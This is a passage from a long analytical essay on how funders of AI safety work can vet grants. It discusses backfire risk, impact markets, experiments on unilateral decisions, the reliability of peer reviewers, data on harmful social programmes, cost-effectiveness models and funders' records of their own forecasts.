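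Suppose every project has the odds of the severe portfolio, with a 2% chance of being worth +1,000 and a 3% chance of being worth −1,000. A funder who makes 100 grants has about a 25% chance of backing more successes than disasters. With 1,000 grants the chance falls to about 7%, and with 10,000 it is almost zero. The funder with 100 grants could have a good record through luck and conclude that the approach works.

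Spreading money across several grants reduces risk much less when the grants depend on the same assumption. If the correlation between any two projects' results is 0.1, the standard deviation of the average never falls below about 0.32σ, however many grants the funder makes. In Muehlhauser's example, the funder was only 70% sure that a policy goal was good. Splitting the money between 50 groups pursuing that goal would make at least one success more likely, but there would still be a 30% chance that any success did harm.

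More projects also mean more chances of an irreversible disaster. If each project has an independent 0.1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% for 100 projects and 63% for 1,000. If one project helps cause a catastrophe, good results from the others may not matter much, whereas an investor can write off a bankrupt company and keep the rest of the portfolio. When the risk comes from what a project does rather than from its budget, splitting the same money into more, smaller grants raises the overall risk.

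### Counting harm without being averse to risk

A funder doesn't have to be risk-averse to turn down the severe portfolio, because its expected value is −1,000. Risk aversion means preferring a safer option to a gamble with the same or a higher expected value, after counting all the good and harm that either might do.

Suppose one grant is certain to prevent 500 deaths and another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. In a simple model of risk aversion, a funder chooses the grant with the highest average square root of the number of deaths prevented. The certain grant scores √500, or about 22.4. The gamble scores 0.1 × √5,000, or about 7.1, the same as certainly preventing 50 deaths. The funder would therefore rather prevent 51 deaths for certain than take the gamble, even though the gamble prevents 500 on average.

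That is hard to defend if the aim is to help other people, since the 5,000th person saved matters as much as the first. A funder can agree with Karnofsky about this and still care a great deal about harm. Suppose the risky grant also has a 5% chance of causing 2,000 deaths. Its expected value then falls from 500 deaths prevented to 400, so even a funder with no aversion to risk should choose the safe grant.

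Ordinary expected-value reasoning can also account for Coefficient Giving's concern about optimistic models. If past experience suggests that a claimed 10% chance of success is usually nearer 8%, the risky grant prevents only 400 deaths on average, even if it has no chance of doing harm. That correction alone justifies the safer choice. A funder who also penalises the grant for being uncertain may count the same problem twice.

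A strict rule about worst cases is different, because it ignores probabilities. A project with a 10% chance of +1,000 and a 1% chance of −1,000 has an expected value of +90, but anyone who finds −1,000 unacceptable must refuse it. A project with a 10% chance of +200 and a 60% chance of −50 would pass because its worst case is much milder, although its expected value is −10. Karnofsky checked worst cases in 2016 to find projects that needed more vetting, which is a sensible use. As the only test for harm, this check would miss projects that often do moderate damage.

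Some funders may give harm extra weight because they think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If harm counts double, the mild portfolio is still worth +200. It remains worth funding in full unless a unit of harm counts for more than 2.5 units of benefit. Funders who disagree about the ethics of risk could therefore agree about many grants if they agreed on the likely benefits and harms.

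### Markets that pay only for success

An impact market makes charity even more like venture capital. Investors fund a project at the start in return for certificates, which are shares in the credit for what it achieves. If the project succeeds, a foundation buys the certificates. In an example from Manifund, a funding platform, an investor's half share in a project is worth $3,000 at first. A foundation later values the whole project at $18,000, so he sells his half for $9,000.

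Impact markets are attractive because a foundation only has to judge which projects worked, which is often easier than predicting which ones will. Investors make the predictions and risk their own money. The Impact Markets team, three people who ran an early marketplace, argued that a foundation expecting a tenth of its grants to succeed could cut its work by a factor of ten.

In *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) object that a certificate is never worth less than zero. If a project's value is X, investors receive at most max(X, 0), so they lose no more on a catastrophe than on a project that achieves nothing. A funder with perfect vetting also got max(X, 0) in the earlier formula, but by rejecting harmful projects, whereas investors in an impact market can get it while those projects go ahead.

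If a foundation paid the full value of every success, investors would receive 1,000 units for the mild portfolio and 2,000 for the severe one. Investors who cared only about profit would prefer the severe portfolio, although it leaves the world 1,000 units worse off. They would also have no financial reason to pay for vetting that prevented harm.

*Impact Markets* (Scott Alexander, 2022) describes a hypothetical $1 million project that would rid Senegal of malaria, a benefit worth $5 million, but has a 25% chance of causing cancers that do $100 million of damage. On average, the project does about $20 million of net harm. Yet investors have a 75% chance of receiving $5 million and otherwise receive nothing, so they expect $3.75 million back on their $1 million.

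This can be worse than the unilateralist's curse, which requires at least one funder to believe that a harmful project is good. In an impact market, investors may all think a project is harmful and still expect to profit. One participant in the debate used OpenAI as an illustration, without claiming that the company is harmful. If investors had seen a 10% chance that someone would later pay $1 billion for credit for founding it, its certificates could have been worth $100 million from the start, even if everyone thought founding it was a mistake. Betting against the certificates wouldn't help, because $100 million would be the right price.

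The Impact Markets team replied that prizes already reward people for results without penalizing them for harm, and don't routinely cause catastrophes. Anyone with money and a large following can offer one. The team ran its marketplace centrally, so it could remove a dangerous project or shut down the whole site. It doubted that investors would put much money into projects the main foundations had shown no interest in buying. A critic answered that no large market yet paid people afterwards for work on catastrophic risks, so creating one could draw in people who would never have competed for a prize.

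Another defence is that society already accepts the same bargain for companies. Limited liability frees shareholders from responsibility for damage they couldn't pay for, and people accept this because it encourages investment in new ideas. The person who made this point asked whether impact markets would do more harm than good. Showing that they could fund some bad projects doesn't settle that. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt called their negative view of launching such markets tentative. The bargain looks worst for work on catastrophic risks, where the damage could far exceed what a court could make a company pay.

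The most direct remedy is for foundations to pay no more than a project was worth in expectation when it started. In Alexander's example, they would pay nothing, even if the project had cured malaria without causing any cancer. But they would have to estimate the original risks after seeing the project succeed, when hindsight makes those risks look smaller. One careless buyer could also undo the others' caution, because investors care about the highest price anyone will pay.

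Other proposals would have founders put up a deposit that they lose if the project does harm, or buy insurance against the damage. A fair premium in Alexander's example would be $25 million, enough to stop the project. But someone has to estimate the harm in advance to set the deposit or premium, so vetting is still necessary. And no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed much of humanity.

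The markets people have tried so far were too small to test these arguments. In 2023 Alexander and the company Manifold Markets promised at least $20,000 for successful forecasting projects, and investors funded 18 projects. *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* describes some that collapsed, costing investors their whole stake, and others that did far better than investors had predicted. Forecasting projects of that size had little opportunity to do great harm.

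In *What happened to impact markets* (2026), Manifund reports that its plan to prove impact markets through small tests did not work, because the benefits didn't justify the complexity. It still considers them the best way to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. For now, it suggests that more charitable founders set up ordinary companies. Small funders could buy shares in these companies, and larger funders could reward the companies with prizes. Like stakes in an impact market, these shares can't be worth less than zero, so the system would be simpler but investors would still have an incentive to back harmful gambles.

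## Experiments on unilateral decisions and on reviewers' agreement

How much harm independent funders do by accident depends on how people behave when any one of them can act alone. According to *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, fully rational people would not act on every favourable impression. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested what people do in practice, through eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to written scenarios, and members of the public played economic games.

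In every case, the people able to act shared a goal but had different information about whether acting would serve it. Lewis and colleagues give the real example of a team that synthesised the genome of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its work. One team's decision was enough to make the work public, though other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

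### A game with two boxes

In *Unilateralist*, Baldava describes one of the games and simulates it on a computer. A group must open one of two boxes, which are equally likely to contain a reward. The group opens Box A unless at least one player chooses Box B. Each player privately receives a clue that points to one box and has a known chance of being right, from 51% to 100%. Each player also sets a threshold for how reliable a clue must be for them to choose B.

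Someone playing alone should follow any clue, and would find the reward about three times in four. In a group, the best threshold rises with the number of players, just as funders should be more cautious when more of them could act. Under these rules, the chances of finding the reward are:

| Players | All follow any clue towards B | All require a 76% clue | All use the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
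| 3 | 71% | 83% | 83% (threshold 75%) |
| 10 | 53% | 77% | 90% (threshold 90%) |
| 30 | 50% | 58% | 95% (threshold 96%) |

The 76% column roughly matches how people played, according to Baldava's fit to the experimental data. The average threshold was about 76% for a reward of one cent and about 80% for a dollar, and it hardly rose as groups got larger. These thresholds are about right for three players but much too low for ten. If the reward is in Box A, ten players with a threshold of 76% open the wrong box 46% of the time, compared with about 10% at the best threshold.

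People also differ in how cautious they are, and the least cautious player often decides for the group. Given Baldava's estimate of how much caution varies, ten players would find the reward about 73% of the time, slightly less often than one person playing alone. The exact percentages are uncertain because Baldava's thresholds are approximations.

### Acting on a hunch and avoiding blame

Lewis and colleagues found that people often act when their own information makes acting look only slightly better than doing nothing, even though others may know more. But people also sometimes decline to act when acting looks like a good idea, because they dislike being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome.

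The first tendency is usually stronger, so people act too often. The second reduces this problem when only a few people can act and they know the stakes are high. Lewis and colleagues do not claim that it reverses the problem, but Baldava's fit suggests that it might in the smallest groups. Three players with a dollar at stake had an average threshold of about 80%, slightly above the best threshold of 75%.

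A few large funders considering a project they know to be dangerous are in the more favourable position, unlike dozens of small donors or a funder who hasn't noticed the danger. Nobody worries about being blamed for a harm they haven't thought of, so vetting could make funders more cautious just by showing them the possible harm. But fear of blame is a crude safeguard, because it also discourages people from funding good projects that look risky.

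The game differs from grantmaking in ways that could make the problem larger or smaller among funders. In the game, the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and players know the odds and the size of the reward. Funders can talk to each other, which should reduce the problem. But they may wait years to learn whether a grant did harm, or never find out, so they have less chance to learn caution from experience. The professionals in the scenario studies knew more about serious decisions than the game's players did, but they were responding to hypothetical cases.

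### Two committees, the same papers

The curse also depends on how much evaluators' judgments differ. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured this by sending a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the larger experiment, which they ran in 2021 on 882 papers. Neither committee knew that another was reading the same paper.

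The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with 77% if both had chosen at random. In the 2014 experiment, the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, recall that most of the discussion afterwards was about the committees agreeing on only around half of the papers they accepted.

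Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. If a near miss counts as agreement, the 2021 figure falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But for 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. When the organisers later showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, 48% of those who replied said the paper could have gone either way, 45% stood by their own decision, and 7% thought the other committee had been right.

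The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 to highlight in talks and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This was 8% better than chance, whereas the decisions to accept or reject were 35% better. Committees choose highlights partly for their broad interest, so highlights are not quite the same as hits. Still, the result supports the hits-based funders' suspicion that a panel will struggle to recognise the biggest successes in advance. It also suggests that a very high funding bar makes decisions more arbitrary.

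Some authors may have exaggerated the disagreement by putting more effort into answering the committee that liked their paper better. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher score.

### Reviewers of grant applications

Funders, unlike conference reviewers, must judge plans rather than finished work. The largest recent study of grant reviewers, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), uses records rather than an experiment. It covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The rest comes from who happened to review each application and under what circumstances.

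A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the scores of the three to five people who typically reviewed an application raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. Researchers often treat 0.75 as good. To reach that level, the Norwegian Cancer Society would need eight reviewers per application and the Foundation Dam, a health charity, would need 14.

Choosing different reviewers would not reduce disagreement much. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from individual reviewers who tended to disagree with their colleagues. Experts picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed more than ordinary panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement. Reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed less, by about 6%. Hesselberg and colleagues expect only small improvements from clearer criteria and more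 structured reviews.

Discussion can make reviewers look more reliable than they are. Elizabeth Pier and her colleagues assembled panels of experienced reviewers for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and gave them real grant applications. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before they met. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. The members of each panel had moved toward a shared opinion, but that opinion differed from panel to panel. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* quotes Pier asking whether it would be better for reviewers not to meet.

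But the NIH had eventually funded every application in Pier's experiment, some immediately and others after revision. That makes low agreement much more likely. Suppose the quality of all applications has a variance of 1, and each reviewer's errors also have a variance of 1. Half the variation in scores then reflects quality, so the reliability is 0.5. If the applications are all good, and their quality has a variance of only 0.1, the reliability falls to 0.1/1.1, or 0.09, even though the reviewers are as good as before. The narrow range of quality may not fully explain the low agreement, though. Another experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications, also found low agreement, even though half the applications had been turned down.

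By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement between reviewers of European Union research fellowships and training grants, even before they discussed a proposal. The paper suggests that this may be partly because most of the proposals were good. If reviewers give nearly every proposal a five or a six out of seven, their scores will be close together even if they disagree about which proposals are best.

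Screening out bad proposals and drawing lots among the rest depends on reviewers being better at recognising bad proposals than good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* seems to show that they are. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for poorer applications, but in only 33–35% for the top ones. The reviewers' expertise made no difference.

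That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it could arise just from reviewers rejecting more applications than they approve. If two reviewers each independently marked a quarter of applications as fundable at random, the second would agree with 75% of the first's rejections but only 25% of the first's approvals.

### From agreement to accuracy

Disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be. If whatever is peculiar to one review is random error, then

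Vetting accuracy ≤ √reliability

A single review at the Foundation Dam has a reliability of 0.18, so its accuracy can be at most 0.42. Averaging the usual four or five reviews raises the reliability to 0.50 and the maximum accuracy to 0.71. In cause A from the earlier examples, where the average project is worth 1 unit and the standard deviation is 3, this would raise the most that vetting could add from 0.16 to 0.44 units per project. For a $1 million grant, where a unit is worth $1 million, that increase easily pays for a few more reviewers.

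At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reviewed the same papers, and the correlation between their average scores was 0.586. This implies that one committee's scores could have a correlation of up to about 0.77 with the papers' true quality. Vetting could therefore be very useful, even though each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

These are upper limits on accuracy, and the true accuracy could be anywhere below them. Two reviewers who both scored applications by the applicant's fame would agree almost perfectly but might learn nothing about the project. Measuring accuracy requires comparing the scores with what the projects later achieved.

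The ceiling can also be too low for an individual reviewer when reviewers know different things. Suppose a lawyer and a chemist read a proposal to regulate AI in chemical laboratories. The lawyer sees that a court would strike the rule down, and the chemist sees that it would prevent accidents. Their scores differ widely, but both have noticed something true. Averaging the scores would hide what each knows, so a funder should ask for their reasons.

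### Agreement about possible harm

None of these experiments asked reviewers to identify AI safety projects that would do harm. The closest comparison comes from NeurIPS, where reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review for reasons including privacy, discrimination and harmful uses of the research. In the 2021 experiment, one committee flagged 23 of the 882 papers and the other flagged 22, but both flagged the same paper in only three cases. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers' uncertainty about which papers to flag.

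Ecologists estimate fish populations by tagging some fish and counting how many turn up in a second catch, and the same method can estimate how much each committee missed. The first committee flagged 23 papers and the second flagged 22, with three papers in common, so the first found 14% of the second's papers and the second found 13% of the first's. If every flag was justified and all the problems were equally easy to spot, about 169 papers deserved a flag, and the two committees together found only 42.

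That would be a poor result for a funder with many dangerous projects. In the severe portfolio described earlier, stopping a quarter of the harm without losing any successes improves the total from −1,000 to −250, which is still worse than funding nothing. The committees probably missed even more than this estimate suggests if some problems were easier to notice than others, but they may have missed much less if many of the flags were false alarms. Nobody checked which papers went on to do harm, so the experiment can't show how much the committees missed.

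Funders may therefore need different rules for approving a project and for raising an alarm about one. In the models, requiring two people to approve a grant stops many harmful projects. But a rule that two people must notice a danger before anyone investigates would have left 39 of the 42 flagged papers unexamined.

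## Records of past programmes and grants

Researchers in some other fields, unlike the NeurIPS organisers, have measured the effects of what they studied. Their records of hundreds of programmes give an idea of how often well-meant work makes things worse.

### How often social programmes do harm

Benjamin Todd and his colleagues collected many of these records in 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* One dataset, from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, covers about 370 American social policies, from drug addiction to higher education. The institute converts each policy's benefits into dollars and divides them by its cost. A ratio of 5 means each dollar spent produced $5 of benefits. A ratio of −0.8 means each dollar spent left people 80 cents worse off, before counting the dollar itself.

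About 70 of the policies, or 19%, had negative benefits.

| Benefit-cost ratio | Policies with positive benefits | Policies with negative benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5 | −0.8 |
| Mean | 22 | −8 |
| Average of the most extreme 2.5% | 360 | −140 |

Both groups have a heavy tail. The worst 2.5% of the harmful policies, only about two policies, account for nearly half of the measured harm. Todd treats this as evidence for the negative tail that Kokotajlo and Oprea predicted.

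Even so, a funder who spent the same amount on every policy would have gained about $16 per dollar, and the harmful policies would have cancelled only about a twelfth of the benefit from the others. To be worthwhile here, vetting would have to stop harm at about 12 times the rate at which it lost successes, compared with more than 2.5 times in the mild portfolio described earlier. On these figures, a funder of social policy should worry more about missing the best programmes than about backing a harmful one.

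A low-cost programme can have an extreme ratio without doing a large amount of harm, because the programme's cost is in the denominator. A programme that costs $100 per person and does $14,000 of damage has a ratio of −140, and so does one that costs $10 and does $1,400 of damage.

The share of programmes that did harm varied by field. Negative results were rare in the health datasets but made up 10–20% of results in social policy and education. AI safety projects that try to change laws or opinions seem more like social policy than medicine, because they depend on how people respond. This is only an analogy, and it is of little use for judging technical research.

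### A harmful programme that looked successful

Some of the measured harm could be due to chance. If every policy did the same modest amount of good, and the studies' errors were slightly larger than that benefit, about 19% of policies would still look harmful. The median harmful policy, at −0.8, is close enough to zero that this is a serious possibility.

Scared Straight has much stronger evidence against it, because researchers tested it repeatedly. The programme took young offenders into American prisons to frighten them out of crime, and an award-winning documentary made it famous. 80,000 Hours' *The best solutions are far more effective than others* cites two reviews that each combined the results of many studies. The earlier one, published by Anthony Petrosino and colleagues in 2013, covered nine trials that together randomly assigned nearly 1,000 young people to a prison visit or a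 comparison group. In the seven trials with usable figures, the visits raised the odds of a new offence by about 70%.

A more recent review found no effect, so it is uncertain how much harm the programme did. Neither review found that it reduced crime.

Such a programme could easily keep its supporters despite the harm. Suppose 40% of young offenders would commit another crime without a visit. A visit that raises the odds by 70% takes that to about 53%. Someone who met only the participants would see 47% of them stay out of trouble, and many of those would probably credit the visit. The harm shows only when participants are compared with similar people who did not go. AI safety projects almost never have such a comparison group, because there is only one Congress to lobby and one history of AI to influence.

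### Measured differences and true differences

Todd argues that the true differences between programmes are smaller than the measured ones. He compares this to a lottery in which 1,000 people buy tickets and one wins. The results differ enormously, but every ticket was worth the same before the draw. Some programmes may likewise have succeeded through luck.

Measurement error also exaggerates the differences. The economist Eva Vivalt found that a new study's result typically differs from the average of earlier, similar studies by almost 100%. If earlier studies of a teaching method found an average gain of 10 points, there is about an even chance that the next will find either a loss or a gain above 20. Depending on the field, perhaps 20–50% of published findings fail when other researchers repeat the work.

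Programmes at the top of a ranking have usually benefited from these errors, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Todd cites a calculation that if estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, the best programmes are about half as good as they look. When he repeated the method with a correlation of 0.5, they were about one-fiftieth as good as they looked. He offers this result only to show that the effect can be very large.

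A 2006 survey of health programmes estimated that spending $1,000 on malaria nets would prevent the loss of 90 years of healthy life. By 2022, figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell implied about 6 years, a fifteenth as much. Other donors had funded some of the best opportunities, but Todd thinks most of the fall came from correcting inaccurate estimates. Nets remained among GiveWell's top recommendations, so the original ranking was still useful.

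After allowing for all this, Todd guesses that the best 2.5% of measurable programmes in a field are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, where the raw data suggest 8 to 20 times.

That lowers the value of vetting, because evaluators can act only on differences they can foresee. Suppose results in a cause average 1 unit with a standard deviation of 3, but even the best evaluator could foresee differences with a standard deviation of only 1. Vetting could then add at most 0.08 units per project. A funder who treated the whole spread as predictable would expect vetting to add 0.76.

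Other gaps in the data have the opposite effect, making programmes look better than they are. Trials are expensive, so researchers mostly test programmes that already have serious backers, and many hopeless or harmful ideas are never tested. Studies also tend to measure one main outcome and may miss damage elsewhere. For example, a foreign health programme could cure patients while discouraging the local government from paying for its own clinics.

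The gap in research and advocacy that Todd's critic pointed out could hide some of the worst philanthropy as well as some of the best. Most AI safety grants fund these kinds of work.

Finally, the datasets describe types of programme, while a funder pays a specific team to run one. Todd guesses that plausibly good organisations differ in skill by only about a factor of two, but the gap can be much larger when every step has to succeed. In a ten-step plan, a team that completes each step 95% of the time finishes the whole plan 60% of the time, compared with 35% for a team that completes each step 90% of the time.

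### What modellers assume about AI safety

No comparable dataset exists for AI safety, so people who compare it with other causes have to assume how often its projects do harm. In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a model that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophe prevention. Users can change any input, but the default values give AI projects what Rethink Priorities calls a "nontrivial chance" of increasing the risk of catastrophe.

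For a project to prevent AI disasters that costs at least $8 billion, the default is a 97.3% chance of no effect. If the project has an effect, it has a 70% chance of reducing the risk of extinction and a 30% chance of raising it. Out of 10,000 such projects, 189 would help, 81 would do harm and the rest would change nothing.

The default also makes each harmful result 30% as large as a good one, so harm cancels 13% of the expected benefit. If harmful and good results were equally large, harm would cancel 43%. The project would be bad on balance if harmful results were more than about 2.3 times as large as good ones.

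In a discussion of the model, one of its makers told users to put "very little trust" in these default values. The team had hoped to base them on evidence and expert opinion, but had difficulty getting people to agree. The same person thought the AI project's chance of having some effect should perhaps be set higher, and the chance of that effect being good set lower, since spending billions of dollars is likely to "shake things up".

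In a second report, Rethink Priorities tested how much these assumptions matter. It considered twelve versions of a hypothetical $100 million project to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, from AI or any other source. If the project had any effect, the chance that it raised the risk was 10% in some versions and 45% in others.

Two of the versions differ only in the chance that the project backfires. If we count only benefits to people over the next few generations, the project with a 10% chance of backfiring saves the equivalent of 188 years of healthy life per $1,000. The one with a 45% chance saves 88, which is still more than four times the report's estimate for malaria nets. A funder who simply maximises expected value should therefore fund either project ahead of nets, though learning which kind they had would be very valuable.

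The ranking changes for a funder who gives extra weight to the possibility of wasting money or making things worse. Even a slight extra weight makes every version with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing. The versions with a 10% chance can still be better than doing nothing if the extra weight is small to moderate.

All twelve versions assume that a harmful result is at most as large as a good one. This excludes the projects that most worry people who expect a heavy negative tail, such as one with a small chance of helping and a smaller chance of doing far more damage. The finding that risky projects still beat malaria nets depends partly on this assumption.

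Rethink Priorities built a newer model in 2026 to advise donors who give through funds. *How the Donor Compass model works* scores an AI safety fund for a donor who cares only about people, including those in the far future. The fund's average score across all simulated results is about 1.1 × 10³⁰. When the model gives less and less weight to the most optimistic 2.5% of results, the score falls to −2.7 × 10³¹. The same change barely affects GiveWell's score.

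The adjustment removes the extreme benefits and leaves the extreme harms at full weight, so it always makes a project with both look worse. The reversal therefore does not show that most AI safety work is harmful, but it does show that in this model the whole case for the AI fund depends on a few unlikely results. The scores of funds for preventing pandemics and nuclear war also go from positive to negative, but their negative scores are about a fiftieth the size of the AI fund's.

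Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* says that many of the model's inputs are informed guesses and that the model doesn't capture two kinds of harm well. The first is the damage one bad project can do to the prospects of related ones. The paper describes this as most relevant to AI, because several groups may be trying to influence the same government. The second is the harm from projects that backfire. The model assumes that extra money does less good as a fund grows, but it doesn't separate projects that are less likely to succeed from those that are more likely to backfire. That distinction could matter a great deal if AI safety funding grows several times over.

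When it launched the model, Rethink Priorities argued that donors rely too much on their general picture of a cause, even though projects within one cause differ greatly in their risk of having no effect or doing harm. But the model scores whole funds, because Rethink Priorities doesn't have the staff to assess a wide range of individual projects. It relies on the funds to vet them.

The 30% in the 2023 model is an assumption about projects that have an effect, while the 19% in the social policy data is a measurement of programmes that had been tested. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, and a funder cannot use either to determine what share of AI safety grants do harm.

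### Whether reviewers' scores predicted results

A funder that can't look up how often projects do harm could still check how accurate its own past judgments were. In the largest test of this kind, *Big names or big ideas* (2015), the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared reviewers' scores with later results for more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008.

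A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The pattern remained after Li and Agha allowed for the applicant's publication record, past grants and institution, so reviewers seem to have judged something in the proposals themselves, not just the applicants' reputations.

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall objected that this was little help in practice. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), they reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% and found that scores predicted productivity poorly within that group. The NIH often funds only about one application in ten, so its hardest choices are between applications that all score well.

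The two findings are compatible. Li and Agha's sample included grants from years when the NIH could afford to fund weaker applications, and telling a strong proposal from a weak one is easier than ranking the strong ones. A real 15% difference in average citations can also be small compared with the differences between individual grants.

Neither analysis could show how the rejected applications would have turned out. As in Pier's experiment, leaving out the weaker applications can make reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality of all applications, and the funder accepts the top-scoring fifth. Among the accepted grants, the correlation falls to about 0.26. A funder with records of only its accepted grants could conclude that vetting hardly works, even if its most useful decisions were the rejections.

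Records that leave out rejected proposals can also hide reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers always turned down a certain kind of brilliant but odd proposal, the records would not show it. Funders could learn more by following some rejected applicants who found money elsewhere, though those applicants are probably better than the average rejected applicant. Choosing among borderline proposals by lottery would give a fairer comparison of funded and rejected applicants, since only chance would decide who was funded.

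Publication and citation counts also don't fall when research does harm. A paper that explained how to make a virus more dangerous could attract many citations and help its authors get patents, which would make it a success by Li and Agha's measures.

### A review of AI safety grants

Nuño Sempere attempted something similar for the Long-Term Future Fund, which is much closer to AI safety and supports it among other work. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), he looked up what had become of 23 grants, worth $803,650 in total, that the fund had made at least two years earlier. He spent a short time on each grant, mostly searching online.

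| Outcome | Grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants with little information all succeeded, the figure would be 74%. Sempere at first took the lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

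He found the success rate intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. The rate can't show whether it was, since a hits-based fund may do very well even if most of its grants fail, and a fund whose grants all went as expected could have done little good if it expected little from them.

People who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better, which is the most useful finding for vetting. A funder can easily check an applicant's record, but Sempere notes that relying on it favours people who could afford to work for free first.

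One of the grants shows how much easier it is to measure activity than value. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but acknowledged that the important question was whether the videos led people to become researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly. View counts also would not distinguish a viewer who went on to make AI safer from one who went on to make it more powerful.

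None of the five categories is for harm. A project that had made things worse might appear under "not successful", or under "more successful than expected" if it had achieved a harmful goal. Even checking all 23 grants for harm and finding none would leave it uncertain how many of the fund's grants were harmful. A sample of that size would contain no harmful grants about 5% of the time if 12% of the fund's grants were harmful, and 63% of the time if 2% were.

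Sempere was more independent than a funder reviewing its own grants, and he left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. But he also knew less about the grants than a funder would. He couldn't read the Russian website of a Moscow community centre that received $50,000, and he relied largely on the organiser, who said the grant had kept the centre going until it could support itself. He rated the grant as successful as expected.

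He shared most of his assessments only with some of the fund's managers, because a public verdict of failure could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because his judgment might be wrong. Those are good reasons, but a finding of harm would hurt people more, so it is even less likely to become public. Other funders considering the same applicant would then not learn of it.

### Funders' forecasts

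Some funders write down predictions when they make a grant and check them later. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how staff at Open Philanthropy did this. For example, an investigator might record a 70% chance that a grantee would reach its first milestone within a year. By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready to check, and the staff had judged 743 of them true or false.

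Prieto reports a reasonably good Brier score for staff forecasts. The score is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. He attributes the result mostly to good calibration, meaning that events staff gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Staff had more room to improve their resolution, which is the ability to give higher chances to events that happen than to those that don't.

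For vetting, resolution matters more than calibration. Suppose 60% of all grantees reach their milestones. An evaluator who gives every grantee a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish between grantees. Her Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). Another evaluator gives half the grantees a 90% chance and the other half 30%, and the two groups succeed at those rates. She is equally well calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.15.

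For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the correlation between forecasts and results follows directly from the two scores:

Correlation = √(1 − Brier score ÷ Brier score from always forecasting the average)

Both evaluators would be reported as well calibrated, but the first's correlation is zero and the second's is √(1 − 0.15/0.24), or about 0.61. The second could be very useful to a funder, while the first could add nothing to the choice of grantee.

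Prieto's colleagues did not seem to be less accurate when they forecast further ahead. But about half of their predictions covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more. They may also have chosen long-range questions that were easier to answer. Their record therefore gives little evidence about whether a grant made today will reduce the danger from AI systems that don't yet exist.

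GiveWell has a similar record for its own grants, most of which go to global health. GiveWell (2024) gathered the 660 forecasts it had made between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results. It called its overall score reasonable, and events that its staff considered more likely tended to happen more often. But it concluded that it had a lot of work to do before forecasting became really useful for its research.

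Both records depend on the funders' own staff. At Open Philanthropy, the person who investigated a grant usually also decided whether the predictions had come true, often while considering whether to renew it. That person knows the project well but has a reason to see it as a success. There is little room for bias in answering a clear question, such as whether a group hired three researchers by June, but much more in judging whether its research was valuable.

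Clear forecasting questions tend to be about milestones, such as whether a campaign will hire its staff, meet forty legislators and pass its law on schedule. Forecasters could predict all of these correctly, and the law could still make AI more dangerous.

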